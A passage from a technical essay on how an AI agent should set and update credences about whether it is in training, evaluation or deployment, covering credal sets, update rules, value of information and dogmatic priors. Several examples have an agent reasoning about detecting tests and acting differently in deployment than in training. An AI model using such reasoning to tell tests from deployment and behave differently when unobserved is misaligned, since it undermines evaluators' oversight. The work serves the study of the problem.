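Anna Mahtani, and separately Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, objected that becoming aware of a new possibility can bear on how likely the old ones are relative to each other. If the agent learned about deployment from a notice saying that training had finished, its credence in training should fall relative to its credence in evaluation. A defender could split the change into two steps, in which the agent first adds deployment to its list of possibilities, keeping the old ratios unchanged, and then conditionalizes on the notice.

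That reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the agent had counted every session without a reward signal as an evaluation, because it couldn't think of anything else such a session might be. When it discovers the concept of deployment, it should take the credence for deployment entirely from evaluation. Training stays at 2/3, evaluation falls to about 0.23 and deployment gets 0.1. The ratio of training to evaluation rises from 2 to nearly 3 without any evidence about how often the developer trains or tests the model.

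The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, considers "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looked best according to their prior, even when later evidence makes it look bad. Committing to a policy early in this way can be disastrous if the prior left something out. An open-minded updateless agent therefore revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. It works out what prior it now thinks it should have had at the start, then follows the best remaining policy according to that prior.

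One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can drive on or swerve. The other driver can predict Alice's policy perfectly. If her policy is always to drive on, a normal driver swerves and she gets 0, but a reckless driver never swerves, so they crash and she loses 10. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other driver drives on, both kinds of driver will drive on and she loses 1. Always driving on has an expected value of −10c, where c is the probability that the driver is reckless, so it is the better policy only if c is below 1/10.

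Suppose Alice has never thought of reckless drivers and commits to driving on. The other driver keeps coming, which her prior gave probability zero, and she realises that he may be reckless. If she decides that c, her prior probability that he is reckless, should have been 1/2, then driving on was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she decides that c should have been 0.05, then driving on was worth −0.5, so she drives on. She does this even though a normal driver would have swerved by now, because an updateless agent revises its prior but doesn't conditionalize on what it sees.

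The main objection is that others can exploit open-mindedness. A normal driver who foresees this can keep coming on purpose, to make Alice think of reckless drivers. If she then sets c at 1/2, she swerves and loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against him. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising would leave her open to exploitation, but that means driving on, which has an expected value of −5 under her new prior. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that no policy can always be both unexploitable and best according to the revised prior, and prefers policies that are best according to the revised prior. If Alice endorses the new prior, the occasional loss to a normal driver is worth accepting.

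This reply assumes that the agent has good principles for setting its new prior, but the proposal doesn't specify them. If the principles are bad, anyone can change the agent's credences by mentioning a new possibility. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among the possibilities it has considered. If these are training, evaluation and deployment, deployment gets 1/3. A user can reduce that to 1/6 by describing three more kinds of test, without offering any evidence.

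An agent can be open-minded about its prior without being updateless. It could extend its list, adopt the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and then conditionalize on the customer record as usual. But if the record made it think of deployment, it must choose the credence in deployment that it should have had before seeing the record. If it raised the prior because the record arrived and then updated on the record, it would count the evidence twice.

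### What the designer has to specify

| Rule | What it needs | When it makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Popper function | Credences in every location, given each zero-probability cell | When a cell with probability zero occurs |
| Ordered list of priors | Enough backups to make every cell positive somewhere in the list | When a cell with probability zero occurs |
| Limit of perturbations | A sequence of positive priors | When a cell with probability zero occurs |
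| Reverse Bayesianism | A credence for the new possibility | When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Principles for setting a prior over any list | When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility |
| Positive prior | A probability for every combination of location and cell that can occur | At every update |

For a known list, a positive prior requires little more than a Popper function does. To cover a customer record with a Popper function, the designer specifies a credence in each of the three locations given the record. These sum to 1, so the designer chooses only two numbers. A positive prior requires the probability of a record together with each location, which makes three numbers. The extra number is the overall probability of a record, which can be tiny. A designer who has already written down a sequence of perturbed priors could use one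 of them as the positive prior.

Suppose the designer gives deployment a prior of one in a million, and customer records appear in one test in ten and three deployment runs in ten. After the agent sees a record, its credence in deployment is about 0.000003. Six messages, each ten times as likely to come from a customer as from a test, then raise it to about 0.75. If the prior for deployment were zero, the credence would stay at zero, even if the agent used a Popper function, a backup prior or a limit of perturbations.

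## When the prior is a set of probability functions

A designer who accepts that the agent must give deployment a positive prior still has to choose the number. In the example of the developer who may or may not release a system, self-indication gave a credence of 0.8 in deployment and self-sampling gave 0.36, and the instance knew nothing that could settle which was right. The designer could give the agent both by using a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that together represent an imprecise state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a complete set of precise credences. When evidence arrives, the agent updates every member.

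The lower probability of a proposition is the infimum of the credences that the members give it, and the upper probability is the supremum. These are the smallest and largest credences if the set has them, but no member has to reach either bound. If the members' credences in deployment are all the numbers above 0 and below 0.2, the lower probability is 0, although no member gives deployment 0. Square brackets, as in [0, 0.2], mean that a range includes its endpoints, and round brackets, as in (0, 0.2), mean that it excludes them.

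### Why an agent might need a set

The main argument for credal sets is that a single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses should have a credence of about 0.5 in heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may also say 0.5, because nothing favours either side. A credal set can represent the difference, with a single value of 0.5 for the familiar coin and the whole range [0, 1] for the unknown one. It can also distinguish an agent that knows half its developer's runs are deployments from an agent that knows nothing about its developer.

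Defenders of single priors reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives, because one more toss hardly moves a credence based on a hundred tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this doesn't explain why people would rather bet on the familiar coin. It also warns against treating the width of a range as a measure of ignorance, since someone who hears two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other can have a wide range despite having plenty of evidence.

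An agent with a credal set also avoids the awkward choice of which possibilities to list. Dividing credence equally gave deployment 1/3 or 1/6, depending on how many other possibilities were listed, and a credal set can include probability functions that assign each value.

### Three degrees of positivity

A single prior either gives a cell positive probability or doesn't, but a set of priors allows three conditions, each stronger than the one before. A designer could require that some member of the set give the cell positive probability, that every member do so, or that the cell's lower probability be positive, meaning that every member gives the cell at least some fixed positive probability, the same for all members.

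Suppose evidence e has probability 0.5 in deployment and 0 elsewhere. A member with credence d in deployment then assigns e probability 0.5d. The table shows which conditions hold for three ranges of d.

| Condition | d in [0, 0.2] | d in (0, 0.2) | d in [0.01, 0.2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some member gives e positive probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every member gives e positive probability | No | Yes | Yes |
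| The lower probability of e is positive | No | No | Yes (0.005) |

Only the open range separates the last two conditions. For a closed set, meaning one that contains all its limits, over a finite list of states, they coincide:

1. Each member is a finite list of numbers that sum to 1.
2. The probability of e is the sum of some of those numbers, so it changes continuously from member to member.
3. A continuous quantity reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set. Some member therefore gives e exactly its lower probability.
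4. If every member gives e a positive probability, so does that one, and the lower probability is positive.

The argument fails at step 3 for the interval (0, 0.2), because the interval contains values arbitrarily close to zero but no lowest value.

Software that stores only lower and upper values loses this distinction. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations* that the lower expected values of all possible bets cannot distinguish a set from its closed version with any gaps between members filled in. The intervals (0, 0.2) and [0, 0.2] have the same lower and upper values, so the stored set again includes the member that assigns probability zero.

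The general theory of incomplete preferences does not require a designer to adopt any of the three conditions. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, represent such preferences by sets of expected utilities without requiring probabilities to be positive. The reasons for a stronger condition must come from what happens when the agent learns something.

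### Two rules for updating

If the lower probability of e is positive, every member can use the ratio formula. The agent's lower credence in a location L is then

lower P(L | e) = infimum of P(L and e) / P(e), over all members P

and its upper credence is the supremum of the same ratios. If the lower probability is zero, some ratios may be undefined, and the theory that the statistician Peter Walley developed offers two ways to continue.

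Natural extension gives up on the members altogether. It allows every credence that the states in e allow:

lower P(L | e) = 0 and upper P(L | e) = 1, if "L and e" and "e without L" are both on the list of states

Regular extension drops only the members that cause the trouble:

lower P(L | e) = infimum of P(L and e) / P(e), over the members with P(e) > 0

The rules give the same result whenever the lower probability of e is positive. They also do so when every member assigns e probability zero, because regular extension then has no members left and returns the full range. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, prefers to keep all the members in that case and use conditional probabilities the designer has specified directly, as with a Popper function.

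Now let d range over [0, 0.2], with e as before. For any positive d, the ratio is 0.5d / 0.5d = 1. For d = 0, it is 0 / 0. Natural extension therefore leaves the credence in deployment at [0, 1], while regular extension makes it exactly 1. Natural extension gives [0, 1] even for the open range (0, 0.2), where every member would update to 1, because the lower probability of e is still 0. If the designer's list of states omits "not deployed, yet e", natural extension also gives 1.

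### Which rule to use

Walley justified regular extension by a condition on bets, which he also called regularity. As de Cooman and Zaffalon state it, the agent accepts a bet exactly when its lower expected value is at least zero and its upper expected value is positive, which means that no probability function in the set gives the bet a negative expected value and at least one gives it a positive expected value.

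Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that takes effect only if e occurs. The bet wins a penny if the agent is deployed and loses £1,000 if it is not. Under a member with credence d in deployment, its expected value is 0.5d pence, which rises from 0 to 0.1 as d goes from 0 to 0.2. Under Walley's condition the agent accepts, and it would still accept if the possible loss were a million pounds. It has therefore committed itself in advance to bet on deployment at any odds once e occurs, which amounts to a credence of 1. An agent that requires a positive expected value under every member refuses the bet, because the expected value is zero when d = 0, and this refusal fits natural extension.

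Unlike a requirement of positive priors, Walley's condition therefore permits zeros and specifies how the agent should proceed despite them.

De Bock gives a more direct argument for regular extension. Once e has occurred, any member of the set that gave e probability zero was at least partly wrong, and the agent still has members that gave it positive probability. The argument is most convincing if the members are candidates for a single correct prior, because e then refutes some of them. De Bock nevertheless calls the choice "a matter of personal preference".

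Natural extension appeals to someone who wants to infer only what consistency with the prior requires. Miranda proves in *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces* that, for finite lists of states, natural extension gives the widest consistent range and regular extension gives the narrowest. In the example, consistency therefore permits any lower credence in deployment from 0 to 1.

Miranda and Zaffalon (2009) show in *Natural extension as a limit of regular extensions* that natural extension gives the limit of the results that regular extension gives for a suitable sequence of slightly different sets. This favours the cautious rule. In the example, we can add members that give "not deployed, yet e" a probability of up to ε. One of them has d = 0 and gives e the probability ε, so its credence in deployment after e is 0. Regular extension now gives [0, 1], however small ε is. Its answer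 of 1 for the original set depended on the designer being exactly right that e never occurs outside deployment.

### A jump from certainty to zero

The same fragility appears if every member gives e the same small probability δ outside deployment. A member with credence d now has a credence in deployment, after e, of

0.5d / (0.5d + δ(1 − d))

For d = 0 this is zero for any positive δ, so under regular extension the lower credence falls from 1 to 0 as soon as δ is positive. Cattaneo proves in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* that both standard rules can jump in this way when the lower probability of the evidence is zero and the upper probability is positive. Natural extension avoids the jump in this example only because its interval was already [0, 1].

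One of Cattaneo's examples uses a standard statistical model to estimate how likely a tenth trial is to succeed after seven reported successes in nine trials. Regular extension gives a lower probability of 0.7 if the reports are always correct, but 0 if there is any chance that a report is wrong.

Cattaneo proposes discarding the members that made the evidence very unlikely, as well as those that made it impossible. The agent keeps a member only if

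P(e) ≥ α × upper P(e)

for a chosen α between 0 and 1. The table compares this with regular extension in the deployment example, using α = 0.1.

| Probability of e outside deployment | Regular extension | Cattaneo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | [0, 0.999] | [0.990, 0.999] |
| 0.001 | [0, 0.992] | [0.903, 0.992] |
| 0.01 | [0, 0.926] | [0.076, 0.926] |

Under Cattaneo's rule, a small change in δ makes only a small change in the answer. The rule also improves on an ordered list of priors, where the agent switches to a backup only when the evidence has probability zero. With Cattaneo's rule, the agent can abandon a member that gives deployment a prior of zero once another member has predicted the evidence ten times as well.

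The drawback is that the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose a set has two members. One assigns probability 0.5 to message A and 0.01 to message B, and the other assigns the reverse. If the agent updates after each message, the first to arrive permanently eliminates the member that gave it probability 0.01. If the agent updates on both messages together, both members survive because each assigns the pair the same probability, 0.005.

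Joint regularity settles part of this dispute. If e can occur outside deployment, the designer must make δ positive. The lower probability of e is then positive, and the two standard rules give the same result. But that result is a lower credence of zero in deployment, because the set still contains a member that gives deployment zero probability. Ordinary evidence can't raise that member's credence in deployment above zero, so the designer might remove it from the set.

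### When every member learns and the set does not

Removing the zeros isn't enough. Let the credence in deployment range over (0, 1), and suppose that a message has probability 0.5 in deployment and 0.005 elsewhere, a likelihood ratio of 100. Every member multiplies its odds on deployment by 100. A member that started at 0.0099 moves to about 0.5, and one that started at 0.0001 moves to about 0.01. In general, the member that ends at r is the one that started at

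r / (r + 100(1 − r))

This number lies between 0 and 1 whenever r does, so some member of the set had it as its prior credence. The range after the message is therefore still (0, 1), which philosophers call belief inertia.

| Prior range for deployment | After one message | After two messages |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.962] | [0, 0.9996] |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| [0.01, 0.99] | [0.503, 0.9999] | [0.990, 0.999999] |

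With the range (0, 1), each member's credence in deployment would become high if enough such messages arrived. But no number of messages is enough for every member, since there is always a lower starting credence that needs more. The agent does respond to the evidence to some extent, because every member's credence rises, and so the message is evidence for deployment according to all of them. The set still puts no limit on how unlikely deployment is, though.

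A probability floor is a stated positive number below which no relevant probability may fall. It limits how many messages are needed to raise the lower credence above one half, which merely requiring positive probabilities does not. With a floor of 0.01 on each side, one message is enough, and with a floor of one in a million, it takes three.

In the (0, 1) set, the combination "deployment and this message" has positive probability for every member but a lower probability of zero. Checking the cells alone would miss this problem, because every member gives the message a probability above 0.005, so the cell passes even the strongest of the three conditions. With the range [0.01, 0.99], the combination's lower probability is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An agent with a credal set therefore needs a stronger form of joint regularity, in which every combination that can occur has a positive lower probability.

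Some philosophers accept inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* quotes James Joyce, who holds that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion. Walley regarded the set of all probability functions as a trivial model of complete ignorance and was not surprised that it fails to learn. He added that a set close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions, as [0.01, 0.99] does.

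### When a floor is not enough

The floor works in the table because every member of the set treats the message as 100 times as likely in deployment. If one member assigned the message the same probability in every situation, the message would not change that member's credence in deployment. If that credence started at 0.01, the set's lower credence would stay at 0.01.

This happens when an agent has to learn from frequencies. Suppose it reads a log of n earlier runs, of which h were deployments, and treats its own run as the next in the series. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, considers members that learn by the formula

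credence in deployment = (λγ + h) / (λ + n)

The number γ is the member's starting credence, and λ is the weight of that starting credence, measured in runs. After a log of 1,000 runs with 500 deployments, a member with γ = 0.1 and λ = 2 has a credence of 0.499. With λ = 1,000,000, the credence is 0.1004. If the set includes members with every positive λ, some credences will stay arbitrarily close to their starting values, whatever the log contains.

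Vallinder proves a general version of this result for coin tosses. Joyce had mentioned, without endorsing it, that an agent might escape inertia by limiting its starting credences to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 and requiring every function in the set to give some probability to every interval of possible biases. Vallinder shows that even with these limits, for any sequence of tosses and any value inside the starting range, some permitted function will have exactly that value after the tosses. The agent's range can therefore grow, but it can't become narrower than it was at the start.

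Bradley's remedy is to limit stubbornness instead. If no member has a λ above 2, the credences after updating on the log lie between 500/1,002 and 502/1,002, or about 0.499 and 0.501. The starting credences can still cover all of (0, 1). If a member has a starting credence near zero and a λ of 2, one deployed run raises its credence to about a third.

That remedy doesn't work for the message with a likelihood ratio of 100, because every member multiplies its odds by 100, even those that start near zero. A designer may need both a floor for evidence that bears directly on the agent's location and a cap on stubbornness for evidence about how often each location occurs.

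### Whether a floor goes beyond the evidence

Both restrictions are awkward for anyone who adopted credal sets so that credences would reflect the evidence and nothing else. Vallinder argues that this motive leads to inertia almost everywhere:

1. A rational agent's credal set contains all and only the probability functions compatible with its evidence.
2. Before any evidence arrives, no value between 0 and 1 is incompatible with it, for any proposition that could be true or false.
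3. So the agent's prior for every such proposition covers at least (0, 1).
4. Updating each member leaves that range as it was, unless the evidence logically settles the matter.

An agent with such a prior could read any number of customer records and remain as undecided as before about whether it was deployed. Vallinder considers this unacceptable. But adding a floor to avoid it abandons the first premise, because the floor excludes probability functions that the evidence doesn't exclude, which was also the objection to single priors.

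*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes the charge more concrete. If the range is [δ, 1 − δ], evidence doesn't determine δ, so two people with the same evidence could choose different values without either being mistaken. The paper also objects that a ceiling on the credence in each toss forces a very low credence that a long series of tosses will all land the same way. That is true of members on which the tosses are independent. With a ceiling of 0.99, they assign at most about 0.00004 to 1,000 heads in a row. But a member that assigns 0.98 to the coin having two heads and 0.02 to its having two tails stays under the same ceiling and assigns 0.98 to the series.

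Bradley replies that a limit needn't be arbitrary just because evidence doesn't fix it. One could add a principle of rationality that requires the lower probability to reach some positive number after a given amount of evidence. The number depends on how much risk of error an agent will accept to learn faster, and agents may reasonably differ about this.

A designer can use this principle to calculate the prior floor for an agent's credences about its location. If the designer decides that one message with a likelihood ratio of 100 should raise the lower credence in deployment to one half, the floor must be 1/101, or about 0.0099. If it should take three such messages, the floor is about one in a million.

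Bradley's reply isn't meant to defend the first premise of Vallinder's argument, and it doesn't, because a willingness to take risks is not evidence about the coin. Vallinder suggests a similar fallback, on which agents may choose how far to go beyond their evidence, and a credal set lets them go less far than a single prior would. This also describes the designer's position. Choosing [0.01, 0.99] for deployment takes a judgement that the evidence doesn't supply, but a much weaker one than choosing 0.1.

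### Evidence that widens the range

A credal set can also become less precise as evidence arrives, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an agent has a precise credence of 0.5 that it is in deployment, and every request carries a tag, 1 or 0. The developer uses one of two codes. In code A, 1 means deployment and 0 means anything else, and code B reverses the meanings. The agent has no idea which code is in use, so its credence x in code A ranges over [0, 1]. Every probability function in the set treats the choice of code as independent of whether the agent is in deployment.

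| Location | Tag 1 | Tag 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.5x | 0.5(1 − x) |
| Not deployed | 0.5(1 − x) | 0.5x |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every member assigns both cells probability 0.5, so no update divides by zero. After tag 1, the credence in deployment is 0.5x / 0.5 = x, which ranges over [0, 1]. After tag 0, it is 1 − x, which has the same range. Whichever tag arrives, the agent's credence in deployment goes from exactly one half to completely imprecise.

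Roger White considers this a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. If the agent knows that its credence will soon be [0, 1] whatever it sees, it seems its credence should already be [0, 1]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each member respects this principle, because its present credence is the average of its two possible later ones: 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5. The agent's states after tag 0 and tag 1 also differ, even though both have the range [0, 1]. A member at 0.9 after tag 1 would have been at 0.1 after tag 0. If the agent then learns that the developer uses code A, its credence in deployment becomes 1 after one tag and 0 after the other. A program that had kept only the range [0, 1] could not make that update.

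A floor limits dilation without preventing it. If x ranges over [0.01, 0.99], so does the credence in deployment after either tag. Fixing x at 0.5 would keep the credence at one half, but the agent would be ignoring the tag because of a number that has no evidence behind it. Whether an agent should ever accept a loss to avoid evidence that would cause dilation depends on how it makes decisions.

Missing information can have a similar effect. In an example from de Cooman and Zaffalon, a patient has a 99% chance of being healthy, and a medical test is always right, but the result is missing. If only negative results go missing, the patient is certainly healthy, and if only positive ones do, the patient is certainly ill. For a doctor who knows nothing about how results go missing, the probability that the patient is healthy therefore widens from 0.99 to the interval [0, 1]. An agent is in the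 same position when a request arrives without the header that usually names its source, since the people who run tests may have removed it. To narrow the interval, the agent would need to know how often headers are missing in tests and in deployment.

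## What zero and near-zero priors do to decisions

How much a prior matters in practice depends on the agent's options. For example, an agent might have to choose between two acts. Act A is careful and has a utility of 0.99 wherever the agent is. Act B skips a precaution, so it has slightly higher utility in training and evaluation but causes serious harm in deployment.

| Act | Outside deployment | In deployment |
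|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | −100 |

If the agent's credence in deployment is d, A has an expected value of 0.99 and B has an expected value of (1 − d) − 100d = 1 − 101d. The agent therefore prefers B whenever d is below 0.01 / 101, or about 0.000099.

An agent with a zero prior for deployment chooses B, and so does an agent with a prior of one in a million, which expects 0.999899 from B. If one run in ten is actually a deployment, both agents average −9.1 per run, whereas A would have earned 0.99. An agent with an infinitesimal prior also chooses B, because 101 times an infinitesimal is less than 0.01.

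The agents choose differently once they have evidence. A single message that is 100 times as likely in deployment as elsewhere raises a credence of one in a million to about 0.0001, which is just above the threshold, so the agent with that credence switches to A. The agent with the zero prior keeps choosing B.

Before any evidence, a merely positive prior changes the choice only if being careful is free. If A paid 1 everywhere, an agent with a zero prior would be indifferent between the two acts, and any positive prior, even an infinitesimal one, would favour A. (This is the kind of bet that strict coherence forbids an agent to consider fair.) When being careful costs something, the size of the prior matters too. The threshold is

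g / (g + l)

where g is how much more B pays than A outside deployment, and l is how much less it pays in deployment. Here g is 0.01 and l is 100.99. If B paid −1,000 in deployment, the threshold would fall to about 0.00001. A designer who wants the agent to be careful from its first message therefore can't set a probability floor without some idea of the stakes.

### What it is worth to find out

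An agent that doesn't know where it is may be able to check before it acts. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a rational agent never does worse, by its own lights, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof, which compares choosing now with choosing after learning which cell E_k of an evidence partition is true:

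1. The expected value of an act is the average of its expected values given each cell, weighted by the probabilities of the cells.
2. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the cells. The most it can expect is the maximum, over acts, of the sum of P(E_k) × EU(act | E_k).
3. An agent that learns first can pick the best act for each cell. It can expect the sum of P(E_k) × the maximum, over acts, of EU(act | E_k).
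4. In each cell, the best act for that cell is at least as good as any act chosen in advance. So the sum in step 3 is at least as large as the one in step 2.

Learning is strictly better unless some single act is best in every cell that has positive probability.

Suppose the agent can check with certainty whether it is deployed, and its prior for deployment is 0.001. Without checking, it chooses A and gets 0.99. If it checks, it chooses B if it is not deployed and A if it is, so its expected payoff is (0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 0.99) = 0.99999. The check therefore raises its expected payoff by 0.00999.

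| Prior for deployment | Best act without the check | Expected value without it | Expected value with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | B | 0.999899 | 0.99999999 | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | A | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.009999 |
| 0.001 | A | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.00999 |
| 0.1 | A | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

An agent with a zero prior on being deployed places no value on the check. If it ran the check anyway, it would give the result "deployed" probability zero, so its update on that result would be undefined. The agent with a prior of one in a million would update correctly, but it values the check at only about 0.0001. A designer who knows that one run in ten is a deployment would value the same check, for that agent, at about 10.1, because it raises the agent's average payoff from −9.1 to 0.999. So a prior that is positive but much too low can leave an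 agent unwilling to look for the evidence that would correct it.

The proof assumes that learning doesn't itself change what the acts are worth. Schwarz's simplest counterexample is a crime novel, which is less fun to read once you know who did it. In another, a reliable predictor has put money into one of two boxes. If she predicted that you would look out of the window to see whether it is raining, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise she put $2 in the white one. You think either prediction equally likely, and Schwarz assumes that looking has no effect on where she put the money. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you conclude that she predicted it and take the black box, but by your credences before looking, the expected payoff of that choice is only 50 cents. Similarly, if evaluators mark down any model that searches for signs of a test, an agent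 might reasonably decline to check.

### Decisions with a set of priors

An agent with a credal set has a range of expected values for each act, so it needs a further rule for choosing. Three common ones are:

- **Maximin:** choose the act whose lowest expected value, over all members of the set, is highest.
- **E-admissibility:** an act is permissible if at least one member gives it an expected value as high as that of any other act.
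- **Maximality:** an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value under every member.

Let the credence in deployment range over [0, 0.2]. A is still worth 0.99, and B is worth anything from −19.2 to 1. Maximin selects A. The other two rules permit both acts, because B is worth more than A when the credence in deployment is zero. Both acts remain permitted if zero is excluded but credences just above it are not. With a floor of 0.01, B is worth at most −0.01, and all three rules require A.

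A low prior looks harmless under maximin here only because the danger is in deployment. Suppose a third act, C, is worth 100 in deployment and 0.98 elsewhere. If the agent's credence in deployment ranges over [0, 0.2], the lowest expected value of C is 0.98, so an agent using maximin prefers A and gives up a possible 100 to gain 0.01. With the floor of 0.01, the lowest expected value of C is about 1.97, and the agent chooses C.

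E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two acts, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose an agent whose credence in deployment covers [0, 1] can guess "deployed" or "not deployed", for a payoff of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or decline to guess and get 0.4. For every credence in that range, one of the guesses has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so declining is never best and E-admissibility forbids it. But neither guess beats declining for every credence in the range, so maximality permits it.

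Good's theorem fails for credal sets. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, shows this with a painted coin example. It has the same structure as the tagged requests in the previous section, where reading a tag in an unknown code widened the agent's credence in deployment from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. Applied to that case, Molinari's bet wins $100 if the agent is deployed and loses $90 if not. Before the agent reads the tag, the bet's expected value is $5 under every member of the credal set. Afterwards, whichever tag the agent read, the expected value ranges from −$90 to $100 across the members.

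An agent that uses maximin would therefore refuse the bet after reading the tag. If it foresees this, it should pay up to $5 to avoid reading the tag. Under the version of maximality that Molinari considers, the agent may pay a small amount to avoid the tag but doesn't have to. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also find in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories. But according to Molinari, they show that taking free evidence is always at least permissible under one form of maximality.

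Molinari defends credal sets by arguing that an agent can value evidence without being willing to pay for it. It can instead defer to its better-informed self, as one defers to a doctor, and Molinari proves that agents with credal sets do this in a precise sense. The proof assumes that every member of the set gives every possibility positive probability, so that the informed credences are always defined. That may clear such agents of irrationality, but a designer who wants an agent to read its tags has a different problem. Requiring a credence of at least 0.01 in each code barely helps, because the bet is still worth anything from −$88.10 to $98.10 after the agent reads its tag. The agent using maximin keeps betting only if its credence in each code stays above about 0.474.

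### Acts the agent is sure not to take

An agent can also assign zero credence to one of its own acts, which causes a similar failure. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by its expected value conditional on the agent performing it. If the agent is certain that it will choose B instead of A, the probability of A is zero, and the value of A is 0/0, which is undefined.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each act would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more than taking the $10, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. Yet with enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

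1. If S has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's logic can prove this too.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S.
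5. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains why keeping the agent slightly unsure what it will do isn't enough to fix this problem. An agent might be almost certain to take the worse act, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking the better act, the agent is damaged and needs repair, so the better act looks bad.

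The same thing can happen with A and B. Suppose the agent is almost certain it will choose B. It gives probability 10^-6 to choosing A because of a fault, which would be worth −5, and 10^-9 to choosing A while working properly, which would be worth the usual 0.99. Every combination of choice and working condition has positive probability, yet the expected value conditional on A is about −4.99. The agent therefore chooses B, which confirms its prediction that it would.

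Causal decision theory avoids the division, so the act needn't have positive probability. It represents the situation as a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the links to the agent's act from its causes, and works out what would follow if the act were set to A. Soares and Fallenstein object that it is unclear how to draw such a diagram for an agent made of circuits, and that the method ignores links that aren't causal. For example, two identical programs that must each decide whether to cooperate are certain to decide alike, but causal reasoning treats the other's choice as fixed, so each defects and gets 1 instead of 2.

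Another remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant describe a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Over many similar choices, it learns the results of each act, as long as it can't predict when it will explore. They object that an act may have different results when done unpredictably than when done as a policy. A security guard whose employer can read his source code might get away with one random theft, but nobody would hire him if stealing were his policy.

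Exploration has a more basic limit in the A and B example. B yields 1 every time the agent tries it in training, so the agent learns nothing there about deployment. It can discover the −100 only by trying B on real users. If it does so in 1% of deployed runs, it loses an average of about 1.01 per run, which is more than A yields.

### A prior that is positive everywhere and still prevents learning

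For predictions, regularity guarantees something like eventual learning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent which gives a hypothesis a prior of d will predict almost as well as that hypothesis does. Under the logarithmic rule, the agent's total penalty exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −ln d, however long the agent runs. For a prior of one in a million, that is about 13.8.

A regular prior does not guarantee good decisions. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical, uncomputable agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses whatever maximises expected future reward, and its prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, which is about as close to full regularity as one could ask for. Yet Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior of this kind can be chosen to make AIXI follow almost any policy.

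Choose a computable policy, such as "never check where you are", and a small number ε. Start from an ordinary prior of this kind. Then add a trap, which is an environment that produces the same observations as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. Give the trap 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary prior. With average rewards between 0 and 1, the argument is short:

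1. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary prior predict the same things, so nothing it observes changes their relative weights. The trap keeps 1 / (1 + ε) of the total, and the ordinary prior keeps ε / (1 + ε).
2. Departing from the policy pays 0 if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so the expected value of departing is at most ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε.
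3. So if the agent expects more than ε from following the policy, it never departs.

With ε = 0.01, the agent will stay forever with a policy that yields 0.02, since it expects at most 0.0099 from anything else. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. Every environment in which leaving the policy is safe and useful still has positive probability, but the agent never sees evidence for any of them because it would have to leave the policy first. In one of their examples, an agent predicting a sequence of bits gets only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

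The construction doesn't depend on AIXI's large list of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a twin that punishes departures and giving the twin much more weight. Leike and Hutter note two exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by long-term punishment. An agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act well with any positive prior in environments where no mistake is permanent.

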